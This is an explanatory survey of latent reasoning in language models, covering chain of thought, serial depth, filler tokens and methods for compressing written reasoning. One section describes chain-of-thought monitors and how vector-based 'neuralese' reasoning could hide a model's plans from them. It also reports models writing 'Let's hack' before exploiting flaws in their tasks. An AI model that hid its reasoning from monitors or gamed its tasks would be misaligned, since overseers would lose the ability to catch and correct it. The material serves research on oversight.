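# Latent reasoning in large language models: compressing, replacing and inspecting the chain of thought

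## Written and unwritten reasoning in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. These models do better on hard questions when they write out intermediate steps before answering, and researchers call this written reasoning the chain of thought, or CoT. Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a model does in its internal numbers without putting it into words. Some researchers pursue it because generating text is slow and takes a lot of computation, while others worry about it because people can read a model's reasoning only when it is written as text.

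### From one token to the next

For example, a model might be calculating how many pens are in 17 boxes of 24. It has written "17 × 20 = 340" and will then add 17 × 4. We assume that "340" is a single token and follow it into the network.

The model first looks up each token in a table that has one row for every token in its vocabulary. Each row is a list of a few thousand numbers called an embedding. The embedding for "340" then enters a stack of layers, probably around 100 in a frontier model according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. Within each layer, an operation called attention mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network then transforms the result. The list of numbers that the model computes for one position at one layer is called a hidden state. This design is called the transformer, and nearly all leading models use it.

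Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Full-bandwidth Transformer* that attention lets a layer use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens, but not what that layer or any higher one computed. The model keeps earlier results in memory (the key-value cache), but a result first formed at layer 60 is available to later tokens only from layer 61 upwards, so the lower layers can't process it further.

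The model converts the final hidden state, which is the output of its last layer, into one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If token j has score z_j, its probability is exp(z_j/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_k/T) over every token k in the vocabulary. Raising T, the temperature, spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. The model then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. The computation from embedding to probabilities is called a forward pass, and it normally yields one new token.

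The model starts the next pass by looking up the embedding of "and" and feeding it into the first layer. It does not reuse the final hidden state that produced "and". If the probabilities were 60% for "and" and 30% for a comma, the next pass receives "and" but no direct record of those probabilities. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) proposes feeding the final state back as well, arguing that it preserves more of this context than the sampled token does.

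### Chain of thought as a loop through text

Writing down "340" helped with the arithmetic because the product emerged in a later layer, and the written token returned it to the first layer as input that every layer could use. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) therefore describes the chain of thought as working memory, and as the only route by which information flows from later layers to earlier ones. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can fit has to pass through text at some point. The number of steps that fit depends on serial depth, the longest run of layer computations that must happen one after another. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates upper limits on the serial depth possible without a readable intermediate step.

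*Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes written and unwritten reasoning with the same formal scheme, in which a model given a question x first produces a trace of intermediate steps and then an answer that depends on both x and the trace. The reasoning is explicit if the steps are written as text and implicit if they remain hidden states. For most purposes, "implicit" means the same as "latent". A company may hide a text chain of thought from customers while its own staff and software still read it, but latent steps produce no text for anyone to read.

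### Why developers want a way out

The most obvious reasons to compress or replace written reasoning are the computation and time it takes. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Latent Space* that every reasoning token requires a full forward pass and a new set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The passes have to run in order because each needs the previous token, and a chain of thought for a complex problem may take thousands of them.

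Many of the tokens in a written chain of thought look dispensable. *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives "so" and "the" as examples of words needed for grammar but not for the reasoning. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. The study had Qwen3-8B solve competition mathematics problems and computed, for more than a million tokens, the entropy of the probabilities from which the model drew each one. Entropy measures uncertainty, and is near zero when one token has almost all the probability. It was below 0.01 for just over half the tokens and above 0.672 for only a fifth.

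"So" may be a poor example, though, because connecting words such as "thus", "since", "however" and "wait" were among the tokens with the highest entropy, where the reasoning could go in different directions. Scores fell much more when the experimenters lowered the temperature only at the high-entropy tokens than when they lowered it only at the others. A method that deletes words by their grammatical appearance may therefore delete some that affect the direction of the reasoning.

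The third complaint about written reasoning is that each token can carry little information. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an often-repeated comparison between a token and a hidden state. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of size V conveys at most log₂V bits, which is 15 bits for a vocabulary of 32,768. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes up 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as many.

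The arithmetic is right, but it compares maximum capacities on only one path, the return from the top of the stack to the bottom. An ordinary transformer already passes whole vectors from one token to the next through its cache. Most tokens also carry much less than the 15-bit maximum. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, four fifths of them had an entropy of at most 0.672, which is less than one bit whether the logarithm is natural or base 2. This does not necessarily mean that the real gap is larger, because entropy measures how uncertain the model is about a token and is a poor measure of what the token contributes to the calculation. A model that is certain of "340" writes it with an entropy near zero, but the rest of the sum still depends on having it there.

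### How much a vector holds and how much a model can use

In practice, vectors fall further short of their maximum capacity than tokens do. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit for each. A chain of N tokens carries at most N·log₂V bits, where V is the vocabulary size. A latent chain of T steps, each with g vectors of d numbers, carries at most T·g·d·B bits, where B is the number of *reliable* bits per number. The figure of 40,960 sets B at 16, which assumes that every stored bit is reliable, but some may be noise or reflect spurious correlations that the model learned in training.

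In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text a single vector can hold. They froze a language model, placed one adjustable vector in front of its input, and tuned that vector until the model reproduced a chosen text. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough to reproduce 1,568 tokens. With the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors have 2,048 numbers and a nominal capacity of 32,768 bits, the vector removed about 2,120 bits of uncertainty about the text. That is roughly 6% of the nominal capacity, or about one bit per number instead of sixteen. If the same rate held for the survey's 2,560-number vector, which is a rough assumption because the models differ, the vector's advantage over a 15-bit token would shrink from 2,700-fold to less than 200-fold.

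A model that can reproduce a text from a vector cannot necessarily reason with that vector. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise under a stricter rule, adding a token only once the model could reproduce everything before it without error. A vector could still store about 1,440 tokens on average for Llama-3.1-8B. They then gave models multiple-choice questions on everyday inference and school science, placing a crammed vector before the text it encoded. Accuracy fell moderately but consistently, even though the input still contained the full text. When the models had to generate their answers, performance collapsed almost entirely, but blocking the vector's interactions in the early layers restored it. The researchers conclude that the vector steered the model into reciting a passage and held little information the model could use for anything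 else.

The experiment shows that a vector's capacity in bits predicts very little about its usefulness. It doesn't show that latent reasoning steps are empty, because nobody had trained those vectors for reasoning. Chen, Leong and colleagues found something similar with vectors that were meant for reasoning. When they trained the small model GPT-2 on school mathematics with the final answer as the only training signal, it did no better with latent steps than without them. Training had not taught the model to use the capacity those steps provided.

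### Four routes

Methods for moving reasoning out of text fall into four groups, based on what a reader can still inspect.

| Route | What changes | What people can still read |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer words | The model reasons in text but writes less of it | The whole chain, as far as the shorthand stays intelligible |
| Vectors in place of words | The model feeds a vector back as its next input where a word would have gone | The answer, and any steps left in text |
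| Repeated layers | Data goes through the same layers several times before each token | Every token written, but none of the passes in between |
| Visual vectors | A vision-language model inserts vectors that stand for visual content | The words around the vectors |

Shortening the written reasoning does not change how the model works. The usual measure of shortening is the compression ratio, the share of the original reasoning tokens that a method keeps, so a ratio of 0.4 means that the method removes 60% of them.

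Replacing words with vectors changes the generation loop. Zhu and colleagues explain that ordinary generation transforms the current state and then decodes it into a token, while latent generation skips the decoding. The best-known case is Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024. In the notation of *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026), the model computes a final hidden state h and takes g(h) as its next input, where g either leaves h unchanged or applies a small learned conversion. After a set number of these steps, the model returns to generating words. A hidden state used this way is called a continuous thought. A soft token is a more conservative variant, a blend of ordinary word embeddings weighted by their probabilities. In the example above, it would be mostly the embedding for "and", with a smaller share of the one for the comma.

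A looped transformer applies one block of layers repeatedly to a changing hidden state, a design called recurrent depth. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes the design as appealing because the depth of the computation no longer depends on the number of parameters. OpenAI chose recurrent depth for GPT-6 Astra and admits that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor, according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 Astra lays the foundations for a new way of reasoning*.

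The vectors in the fourth route, called latent visual tokens, are used for problems where a person would picture the intermediate step. Describing in words where each piece of a puzzle lies can take a long passage and still leave out important details.

Some designs fit more than one row. The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang, Cai and colleagues samples a token in the normal way and fuses its embedding with the previous final hidden state, so the model writes ordinary text while also carrying forward a second, unreadable stream. A fluent transcript therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning went through the transcript, and checking this requires looking at the architecture.

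The surveys divide the field differently, and their labels conflict. Zhu and colleagues use "vertical" for recurrence that deepens the computation and "horizontal" for recurrence that carries a memory along the sequence. Chen, Zhao and colleagues use "vertical" for repeated layers and "horizontal" for latent steps placed one after another like tokens, so methods that feed a hidden state back are vertical in the first survey and horizontal in the second. Li and colleagues sort methods by whether they optimise the internal representations, steer the computation with inserted control signals, or loop the layers. Yu and colleagues, whose survey is the broadest, classify methods by both mechanism (four kinds) and ability (seven), and cover perception, memory and robotics as well as reasoning.

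### Why overseers want to read the reasoning

A developer who can read a model's chain of thought (CoT) can check it for signs of misbehavior. Korbak and colleagues describe the standard tool, a CoT monitor, which is an automated system that reads the reasoning and flags anything suspicious so that the developer can block the action or send it for review. This works surprisingly often, because the reasoning of misbehaving models tends to describe the misbehavior explicitly. Researchers have found phrases like "Let's hack" in the reasoning of models that went on to exploit a flaw in their task.

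Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why such evidence appears. On some tasks, the model has to write out its reasoning because the problem is too long to solve within its layers. On others, it could manage without writing but tends to write anyway. The first reason gives firmer assurance because the next round of training can change a tendency, but that assurance weakens as no-CoT capability grows and models get better at solving tasks with no written steps. Even when a model has to write, only *some* of its reasoning is guaranteed to be in the text, and the incriminating part may be short enough to stay in the hidden states. Overseers want monitorability, which is how well an observer can identify properties of a model's behaviour, such as an intent to cause harm, from what is observable.

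Controllable reasoning is reasoning whose length or course a user or developer can set, which is convenient. The similar-sounding term CoT controllability refers to the model's own ability to alter its written reasoning on instruction. Overseers would like this ability to be low, since a model that can alter its written reasoning could also leave things out.

When a model reasons in vectors instead of text, a text monitor has no reasoning to read. This kind of reasoning is informally called neuralese. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a plan to hack some websites. Anyone looking inside the model would find only a list of several thousand decimals, which nobody yet knows how to read.

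*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for whether text counts as readable, which a developer can apply before training starts. Text passes if the model learnt to produce it by imitating human-made material, and if nobody has since added outputs without a meaning learnt that way or retrained the model to treat the tokens as a code for some other kind of data. Coconut's vectors and blended tokens fail. Shortened text passes, even where heavy penalties on length have made it illegible in practice.

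## Judging how many sequential steps a task needs

Before shortening or replacing a chain of thought, a developer needs to know whether the task depends on it. Recalling a capital city takes almost no steps. Adding a thousand numbers takes one person 999 additions, but a large team could finish in ten rounds by adding pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on. Simulating an arbitrary computer program is harder to divide among workers, because each step depends on the result of the previous one and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead.

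A transformer processes all the positions in its input in parallel, but it can perform only as many sequential steps as it has layers, unless it writes out intermediate results and reads them back. Whether it needs a chain of thought therefore depends on how many of a task's steps have to wait for an earlier one. The length of a person's written solution is a poor guide to this, because it also includes steps that could be done in parallel.

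### What a single pass can compute

Theorists treat a forward pass as a circuit, a network of simple gates whose outputs feed later gates. The circuit's depth is the longest path from input to output. A longer question makes the circuit wider but no deeper, since the number of layers stays the same. TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve with a polynomial number of gates, where a gate may take a majority vote over any number of inputs. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

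Adding numbers is in TC⁰, but evaluating an arithmetic expression with nested brackets probably isn't. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved that no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially bounded width can reliably give the answer directly once the expression is long enough, and that the same holds for systems of linear equations. Both proofs assume that the precision of the model's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length, and that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as theorists widely believe. If the model can write out its working, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations, however long the problem, because the effective depth grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

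In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much the length of the chain affects what a transformer can compute.

| Chain length for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n steps | At most the problems solvable with about log n of memory, a slight expansion |
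| About n steps | Any task that a finite-state machine can do, such as tracking a system with a fixed set of states |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The first two rows are upper limits that hold for quite general transformers. The abilities in the last two rows depend on a more idealised model, in which each attention head gives equal weight to some positions and none to the rest, and each layer can normalise a chosen part of the hidden state. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) identifies numeric precision and depth as the major factors in what transformers can compute when blank tokens are added to the input.

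These theorems concern what *some* setting of the weights could do on ever longer problems. They don't give the length at which a particular model will fail or guarantee that training will find the right weights. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured where small transformers fail on a task that amounts to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a series of rotations. Without a chain of thought, two-layer models kept track for about 8 rotations, four-layer models for about 30, and eight-layer models for about 110. They managed more rotations than they had layers, probably because a network can combine neighbouring rotations in parallel.

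Models that learned to write down the orientation after every rotation were right at every length tested, up to 128. When the researchers replaced the written chain with filler, accuracy fell to about 1 in 60, the rate for guessing. Models trained to record only some of the orientations also did no better than guessing. A four-layer network had tracked about 30 rotations in one pass when its training included the correct orientation at every position, so lack of depth can't fully explain why the partial records failed. A shortened chain can evidently fail because training doesn't teach the model to compute the skipped steps, even when it has enough layers to do so.

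### Counting the longest path

Serial depth is the number of layer steps on the longest path through a computation, and it can differ greatly between written and latent chains. Suppose a model with 100 layers writes 300 tokens. Each token takes one pass and feeds into the next, so the longest path is up to 300 × 100 = 30,000 layer steps. If the model instead uses six continuous thoughts and then writes one answer token, it makes seven passes, so the longest path is about 700 layer steps.

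The figure of 30,000 is an upper bound because it assumes that every token depends on the one before it through all 100 layers. A model may instead use a pass just to copy a number or finish a phrase. Some long chains contain hardly any sequential steps. For example, a chain might list the sum of every pair of numbers in the question. None of those sums depends on another, so a model could compute them all in a single layer, even if writing them out takes hundreds of tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's depth as that of the *shallowest* reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function. Finding that circuit is generally intractable, so they calculate upper bounds too.

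The 700 is an upper bound for the same reason, so the true gap between the two chains could be much smaller than 43-fold. Continuous thoughts may also get more done per step if, as one theory holds, a single vector can follow several candidate paths at once.

For oversight, the relevant measure is opaque depth, the longest run of layer steps without a readable token. The written chain produces a token at least every 100 layer steps, while the six continuous thoughts and the answer take 700 steps to produce one. In this example, switching to vectors cuts the total depth available by a factor of 43 but increases the opaque depth sevenfold.

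A layer is a crude unit of sequential computation because attention involves more operations than a simple multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead count elementary operations on at most two numbers, so adding n numbers takes about log₂n steps. By this measure, the opaque depth of Google's Gemma 3 models is at most 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the larger figure.

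Changing how the model generates text can add far more opaque depth. DiffusionGemma drafts many tokens together and revises them over several rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its opaque depth at up to 608,016 if people can't read the intermediate drafts and up to 23,571 if they can, compared with 21,235 for the corresponding Gemma 4 model.

### Filler tokens and pause tokens

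A chain of thought also gives a model more positions to compute in, and it was initially unclear how much of the benefit came from that alone. Researchers tested this by replacing the chain with filler tokens, such as a row of dots. Early commercial models, including Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than when they answered immediately.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed that a transformer can learn to use dots as filler in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on 3SUM, where the task is to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Each item is a short row of digits, and the sums ignore tens. Half of the training examples contained dots and half contained a written chain listing the sums of pairs. With lists of 12 items, the model scored 100% with dots, while models trained to answer immediately scored 66%, close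 to chance, even with five times as many passes through the training data. With lists of six, both kinds of model could learn the task. On a simpler task of matching pairs, the best scores were 95.1% with a written chain, 93.6% with filler and 78.7% with neither.

The dots work because 3SUM splits into independent parts. The hidden state at each dot can hold the sum of one pair, the next layer can check each sum against the remaining items, and the answer position then looks for a match. But the model learned this only because its training chains were also split into independent parts. It gained nothing from filler after training on dots alone, and almost nothing after training on chains whose later steps depended on earlier results. In most ordinary explanations, later steps do depend on earlier ones, which may be why the early commercial models hadn't learned to use filler.

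Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think Before You Speak*, tried a more general version. They added a special pause token with its own trainable embedding, and ignored the model's output until it had processed the last pause. They pretrained models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, with pauses at random positions making up 10% of each sequence. They then added 10 or 50 pauses before each answer during finetuning and testing. The larger model improved on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, and 8 on commonsense questions. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems that usually take several steps, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. Introducing pauses only in finetuning gave mixed results.

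Pause tokens and dots add parallel computation but no serial depth. A dot's position can attend to earlier positions, and its hidden states can hold new results that later positions can attend to. But the next dot is the same whatever the model has computed, so it can't carry a result back to the first layer as a written "340" can. This is true even if the model generates the dots one by one.

London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, gave the first proof that the extra width lets constant-depth transformers solve more problems. In their experiments, two-layer models with pause tokens learned to tell whether a string has an odd number of ones, and apparently couldn't learn this without them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, showed that a polynomial number of blank tokens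 lets an idealised transformer solve every problem in TC⁰ and nothing outside it. Solving problems outside TC⁰ takes more depth, for instance by looping the layers more times as the input grows.

### What recent models do without writing

Some larger models have since learned to use filler without special training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, had 13 models answer without a chain of thought, with and without the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. The filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations, and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. Several other models, including GLM-5 and Qwen3-235B, did not improve significantly with this filler on either task.

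GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on the arithmetic without a chain of thought or filler. A handful of dependent operations therefore no longer forces a frontier model to write out its steps. However, GPT-5.5's API didn't let the researchers insert text into the model's reply, which may have biased which answers they could score.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains on short chains of equations, where each value depends on the last. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The dots seem to have helped DeepSeek V3 make better use of the depth it already had, rather than adding serial steps. The researchers decoded its hidden states and found that, without filler, it worked through the intermediate values from lower to higher layers at the answer position. With filler, the values appeared in the same order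 of layers but were spread across the dots. In a written chain, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

Filler can also change accuracy when the model isn't using it to work on the problem. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' multiplication tests, Qwen3-235B kept its accuracy gain from filler even when they blocked the filler positions from attending to the question.

Harder problems still depend heavily on the written chain, at least for the open models that He and colleagues tested, which had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Replacing the chain with filler lowered these models' accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a harder competition. These figures may somewhat understate what the models can do in one pass, since they were trained to reason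 at length before answering.

### A three-way test

A developer can run the same comparison on the task at hand. The model answers each problem with no chain, with filler of about the same length as its usual chain, and with the full chain. A useful summary is the share of the chain's benefit that filler recovers:

(filler accuracy − no-chain accuracy) / (full-chain accuracy − no-chain accuracy)

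For Pfau and colleagues' pair-matching task, this is (93.6 − 78.7) / (95.1 − 78.7), or about 91%.

| Result | Likely meaning | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| All three high | The task fits in one pass | Drop the chain or cut it hard |
| Filler close to the full chain, both well above no chain | The model mainly needs more parallel work | Filler or pause tokens |
| Filler close to no chain, both well below the full chain | The model relies on what the chain contains | Keep the dependent steps, or replace them with something that adds depth |
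| Filler between the other two | A mixture of parallel and sequential work | Shorten gradually and watch the accuracy |
| Filler below no chain | The filler is disrupting the model | Change the filler and repeat |
| All three low | The task is too hard for the model | Test easier problems |

The filler has to come after the question, since Brauer and colleagues saw no gain when it came before. Trying several kinds is also worthwhile, because lists of words such as animals and fruits cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to almost zero, partly because the model stopped answering in the required format.

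Cutting the chain off partway is a poor substitute for the filler condition, because the remaining part may already contain the answer. When He and colleagues kept the first half of Qwen3-32B's chains on the 2024 AIME, the model solved 33% of the problems, and 38% of the half-chains already contained the answer.

The third pattern in the table is the easiest to misread, since it doesn't prove that the task is inherently sequential. He and colleagues gave Qwen3 models the rotation task in words. With four rotations, Qwen3-32B scored 62% with its full chain and at most 3% with filler or no chain. But two-layer networks had learned to track about eight rotations in one pass, so four can hardly require more depth than a 32-billion-parameter model has. The Qwen3 models also did just as badly without a chain on versions of the task that a shallow circuit can solve at any length. They seem not to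 have learned how to do the task without writing out the steps, which further training might teach them.

Repeating the test on increasingly long problems helps separate the two explanations. If training the model to answer directly makes it accurate on short problems but accuracy still collapses beyond a certain length, and that length increases with the number of layers, depth is probably the limit. In that case, a fixed number of latent steps will only raise the length at which accuracy collapses, and the number of steps has to grow with the length of the problem.

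## Shortening the written chain

Even when a task depends on the content of the chain of thought, the model may be able to write that content in fewer words. A developer can ask for brevity or reward it during training, but the best-studied approach is to train the model on chains with the less useful words removed.

### How TokenSkip works

In *TokenSkip*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to skip less important tokens, at a compression ratio that the user sets for each question. The procedure has five steps.

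1. The model solves a set of training problems in its usual way, and the developer throws out every chain that ends in a wrong answer.
2. A small scoring model called LLMLingua-2 reads each remaining chain and estimates, for every token, the probability that it is worth keeping.
3. The developer picks a ratio γ at random from 0.5, 0.6 and so on up to 1.0 for each chain, and keeps that share of the tokens, highest scores first, in their original order.
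4. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples made up of the question, the ratio, the shortened chain and the unchanged answer.
5. In use, the ratio goes into the prompt after the question, and the model writes a short chain directly. The scorer is no longer involved.

The score of token x_i is I(x_i) = P(keep x_i | x_1, …, x_n), where n is the length of the chain. LLMLingua-2 learned these probabilities from texts in which GPT-4 had labelled each token as important or not. An older rule scores each token by its surprise, −log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}), and deletes the tokens that a language model predicts easily. This rule undervalues tokens at the ends of sentences, where the result of a calculation often appears. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, pruning with LLMLingua-2 gave better results than pruning by surprise. Pruning with GPT-4o gave better results still, but it cost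 too much to use on large datasets.

The printed formula for the method's threshold is wrong. It sets the cut-off at the γ-th percentile of the scores and keeps everything above it, so γ = 0.9 would delete 90% of the chain instead of keeping 90%. The cut-off should be at the (1 − γ) quantile.

Training takes little compute. Xia and colleagues trained on about 7,500 problems from each of two benchmarks. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, here 0.2% of the total. On two consumer graphics cards, training took about two hours for a model with 7 billion parameters and two and a half hours for one with 14 billion.

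### Where accuracy breaks

The table gives the percentage of problems solved at each ratio. The last column is for the competition problems in MATH-500, and the others are for GSM8K.

| Ratio requested | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.7 | 91.4 | 93.1 | 86.2 | 48.6 |
| 0.9 | 83.2 | 91.1 | 93.3 | 86.1 | 47.8 |
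| 0.8 | 81.6 | 90.1 | 93.2 | 84.3 | 47.3 |
| 0.7 | 80.1 | 89.9 | 93.4 | 82.5 | 46.7 |
| 0.6 | 77.3 | 87.9 | 92.7 | 81.1 | 42.0 |
| 0.5 | 74.4 | 86.0 | 91.4 | 78.2 | 40.2 |

The largest model lost almost no accuracy down to 0.6, while the smallest had lost more than six points at that level. Small drops from a high score can still mean many more mistakes. For example, the 7B model's error rate rose from 8.6% to 14.0% at 0.5.

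Some of the fall on MATH-500 between ratios of 0.7 and 0.6 presumably came from answers being cut off, because the experimenters also reduced the maximum output length in proportion to the ratio, from 1,024 tokens to about 614 at 0.6. With the full 1,024 tokens, the model scored 1.3 to 2.6 points higher than the original at ratios from 0.7 to 0.9, perhaps because the original's longer chains were hitting the limit too.

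Cruder methods did much worse than TokenSkip. When Xia and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to halve the words in its reasoning, it wrote only 11% fewer tokens on GSM8K. Cutting the output off at about half its usual length reduced accuracy to 7%. But there is also a limit to how far TokenSkip can compress reasoning. When ratios of 0.3 and 0.4 were added to the training, the model did not follow those ratios closely, and it followed the higher ones less well than before.

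### One sum at two ratios

Calculating the number of pens in 17 boxes of 24 shows why there is a limit to how short a written chain can be. The full chain below has 30 units, counting each word, number and sign as one and ignoring punctuation.

| Ratio | Chain |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (30 units) | To find the total, we multiply 17 by 20, which gives 340. Then we multiply 17 by 4, which gives 68. So the total is 340 + 68 = 408. |
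| 0.7 (21 units) | Multiply 17 by 20 gives 340. Then multiply 17 by 4 gives 68. So total is 340 + 68 = 408. |
| 0.5 (15 units) | 17 by 20 gives 340. 17 by 4 gives 68. 340 + 68 = 408. |
| 0.5, badly chosen (15 units) | Multiply 17 by 20 gives. Then multiply 17 by 4 gives. So total is 408. |

At 0.7, the chain loses only the announcement of the plan and a few small words. At 0.5, it also loses "multiply", "then" and "so total is", but it keeps every number and the reader can still check each step.

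The chain in the last row is just as short but nearly useless. Without a written 340, the model has to finish the sum in the layers above the one that computed the product. A frontier model can do that for a sum this small, but a small model will often have to guess, and training on such chains teaches it to write totals that don't follow from the written steps. If a later step uses a wrong total, the error carries over.

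The full chain contains 11 numbers and signs, so compression at any ratio below about 0.37 must delete at least one of them. The model could probably do without the second copy of 340 or 68, but further deletions would soon remove something it needs.

Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, tested how much the symbols matter. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on chains pruned by predictability. At a ratio of 0.5, the model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 67.1% to 33.3%. When they protected numbers, operators and logical words such as "if" and "therefore" from deletion, accuracy was 60.8%. The protected chains may also have been longer, since fewer tokens could be deleted, so the symbols might not account for the whole gain. At the same ratio, LLMLingua-2 still removed 32% of the symbols, compared with 51% for pruning by predictability.

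Deleting whole steps hurts accuracy less than deleting tokens from inside them. Qwen2.5-7B scored 75.3% after training on full chains, 73.3% with half the steps pruned by entropy, and 46.7% with half the tokens pruned by the same measure. Different scoring rules also kept largely the same steps. Both methods saved disappointingly few tokens. The step-pruned model still wrote 87% as many as before, and the token-pruned model wrote 97%. The paper's main results for Llama-3.1-8B appear to show token pruning doing less harm, probably because the "step" and "token" columns are swapped. The figures labeled step-level match those given elsewhere in the paper for token-level pruning.

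Researchers have also tried to improve the scorer. LLMLingua-2 was not trained on mathematics, and *CtrlCoT* (2026) retrains it on reasoning chains that GPT-4 has compressed. In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) measure how each token affects the model's own answer, without using an outside scorer. They score each token by a weighted average of necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer when they zero out the token's hidden states, and sufficiency is the rise when they insert those states into a pass that has no chain.

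This reduced Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K by an average of 2.4% over ratios from 0.5 to 0.9, compared with 4.3% for TokenSkip. More surprisingly, the top 30% of tokens by necessity overlapped with the top 30% by sufficiency at a rate of 0.28, about what chance would produce. "Importance" therefore seems to be several different properties, and ranking tokens by a single score means choosing among them.

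### Prompts, rewrites and folded steps

A developer can shorten the chain without retraining the model by changing the prompt. In *Chain of Draft*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) told models to think step by step but use at most five words per step, and added a few handwritten examples. For a problem that asks how many lollipops a boy gave away if he had 20 and has 12 left, the whole chain becomes "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8".

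On GSM8K, GPT-4o's chains shrank from 205 tokens to 44 and its accuracy fell from 95.4% to 91.1%. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chain length fell from 190 tokens to 40 and accuracy from 95.8% to 91.4%. Both models made about twice as many errors, though far fewer than when they answered with no chain.

The best-known figure for Chain of Draft is that it uses as little as 7.6% of the tokens of standard chain of thought. This result comes from testing Claude on whether sentences about sports are plausible, a task on which accuracy rose. *Chain of Draft for Software Engineering* (2025) repeats the figure as if it also applied to mathematics, where the share was about 21%.

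The handwritten examples are essential. Without them, Claude scored 65.5% on GSM8K, barely above its 61.9% when answering directly and far below its 90.4% with a normal chain. Small models struggled even with the examples. Llama-3.2-3B, for instance, fell from 70.7% to 52.5%. Xu and colleagues suspect that models have seen little text in this style, in which case fine-tuning on drafts should help.

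General requests to be concise have a smaller effect. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that "be concise" shortened chains by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.4. It hypothesizes that each problem has a minimum number of tokens that a given model needs to solve it. If so, an ideal scheme that used exactly that number on each problem could shorten chains by a factor of 3.2 to 11.2 at the same accuracy. Nobody knows the minimum in advance, so this range is more useful as an estimate of waste than as a practical target.

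Another approach is to have a stronger model shorten the chains. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *C3oT*, used GPT-4 to condense each training chain, then fine-tuned Llama 2 models on both versions. They paired the original chains with an instruction to reason in detail, and the condensed chains with an instruction to reason as briefly as possible. At inference, they always gave the model the second instruction.

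Keeping the long chains in the training data made a large difference. The 7B model scored 31.0% on GSM8K after training on short chains alone and 36.9% after training on both short and long ones. It scored slightly higher, 37.4%, after training on long chains alone, but training on both made its chains 57% shorter. On commonsense questions, training on both beat training on long chains alone. TokenSkip also keeps some full chains in its training data, so a developer building a similar dataset should probably do the same.

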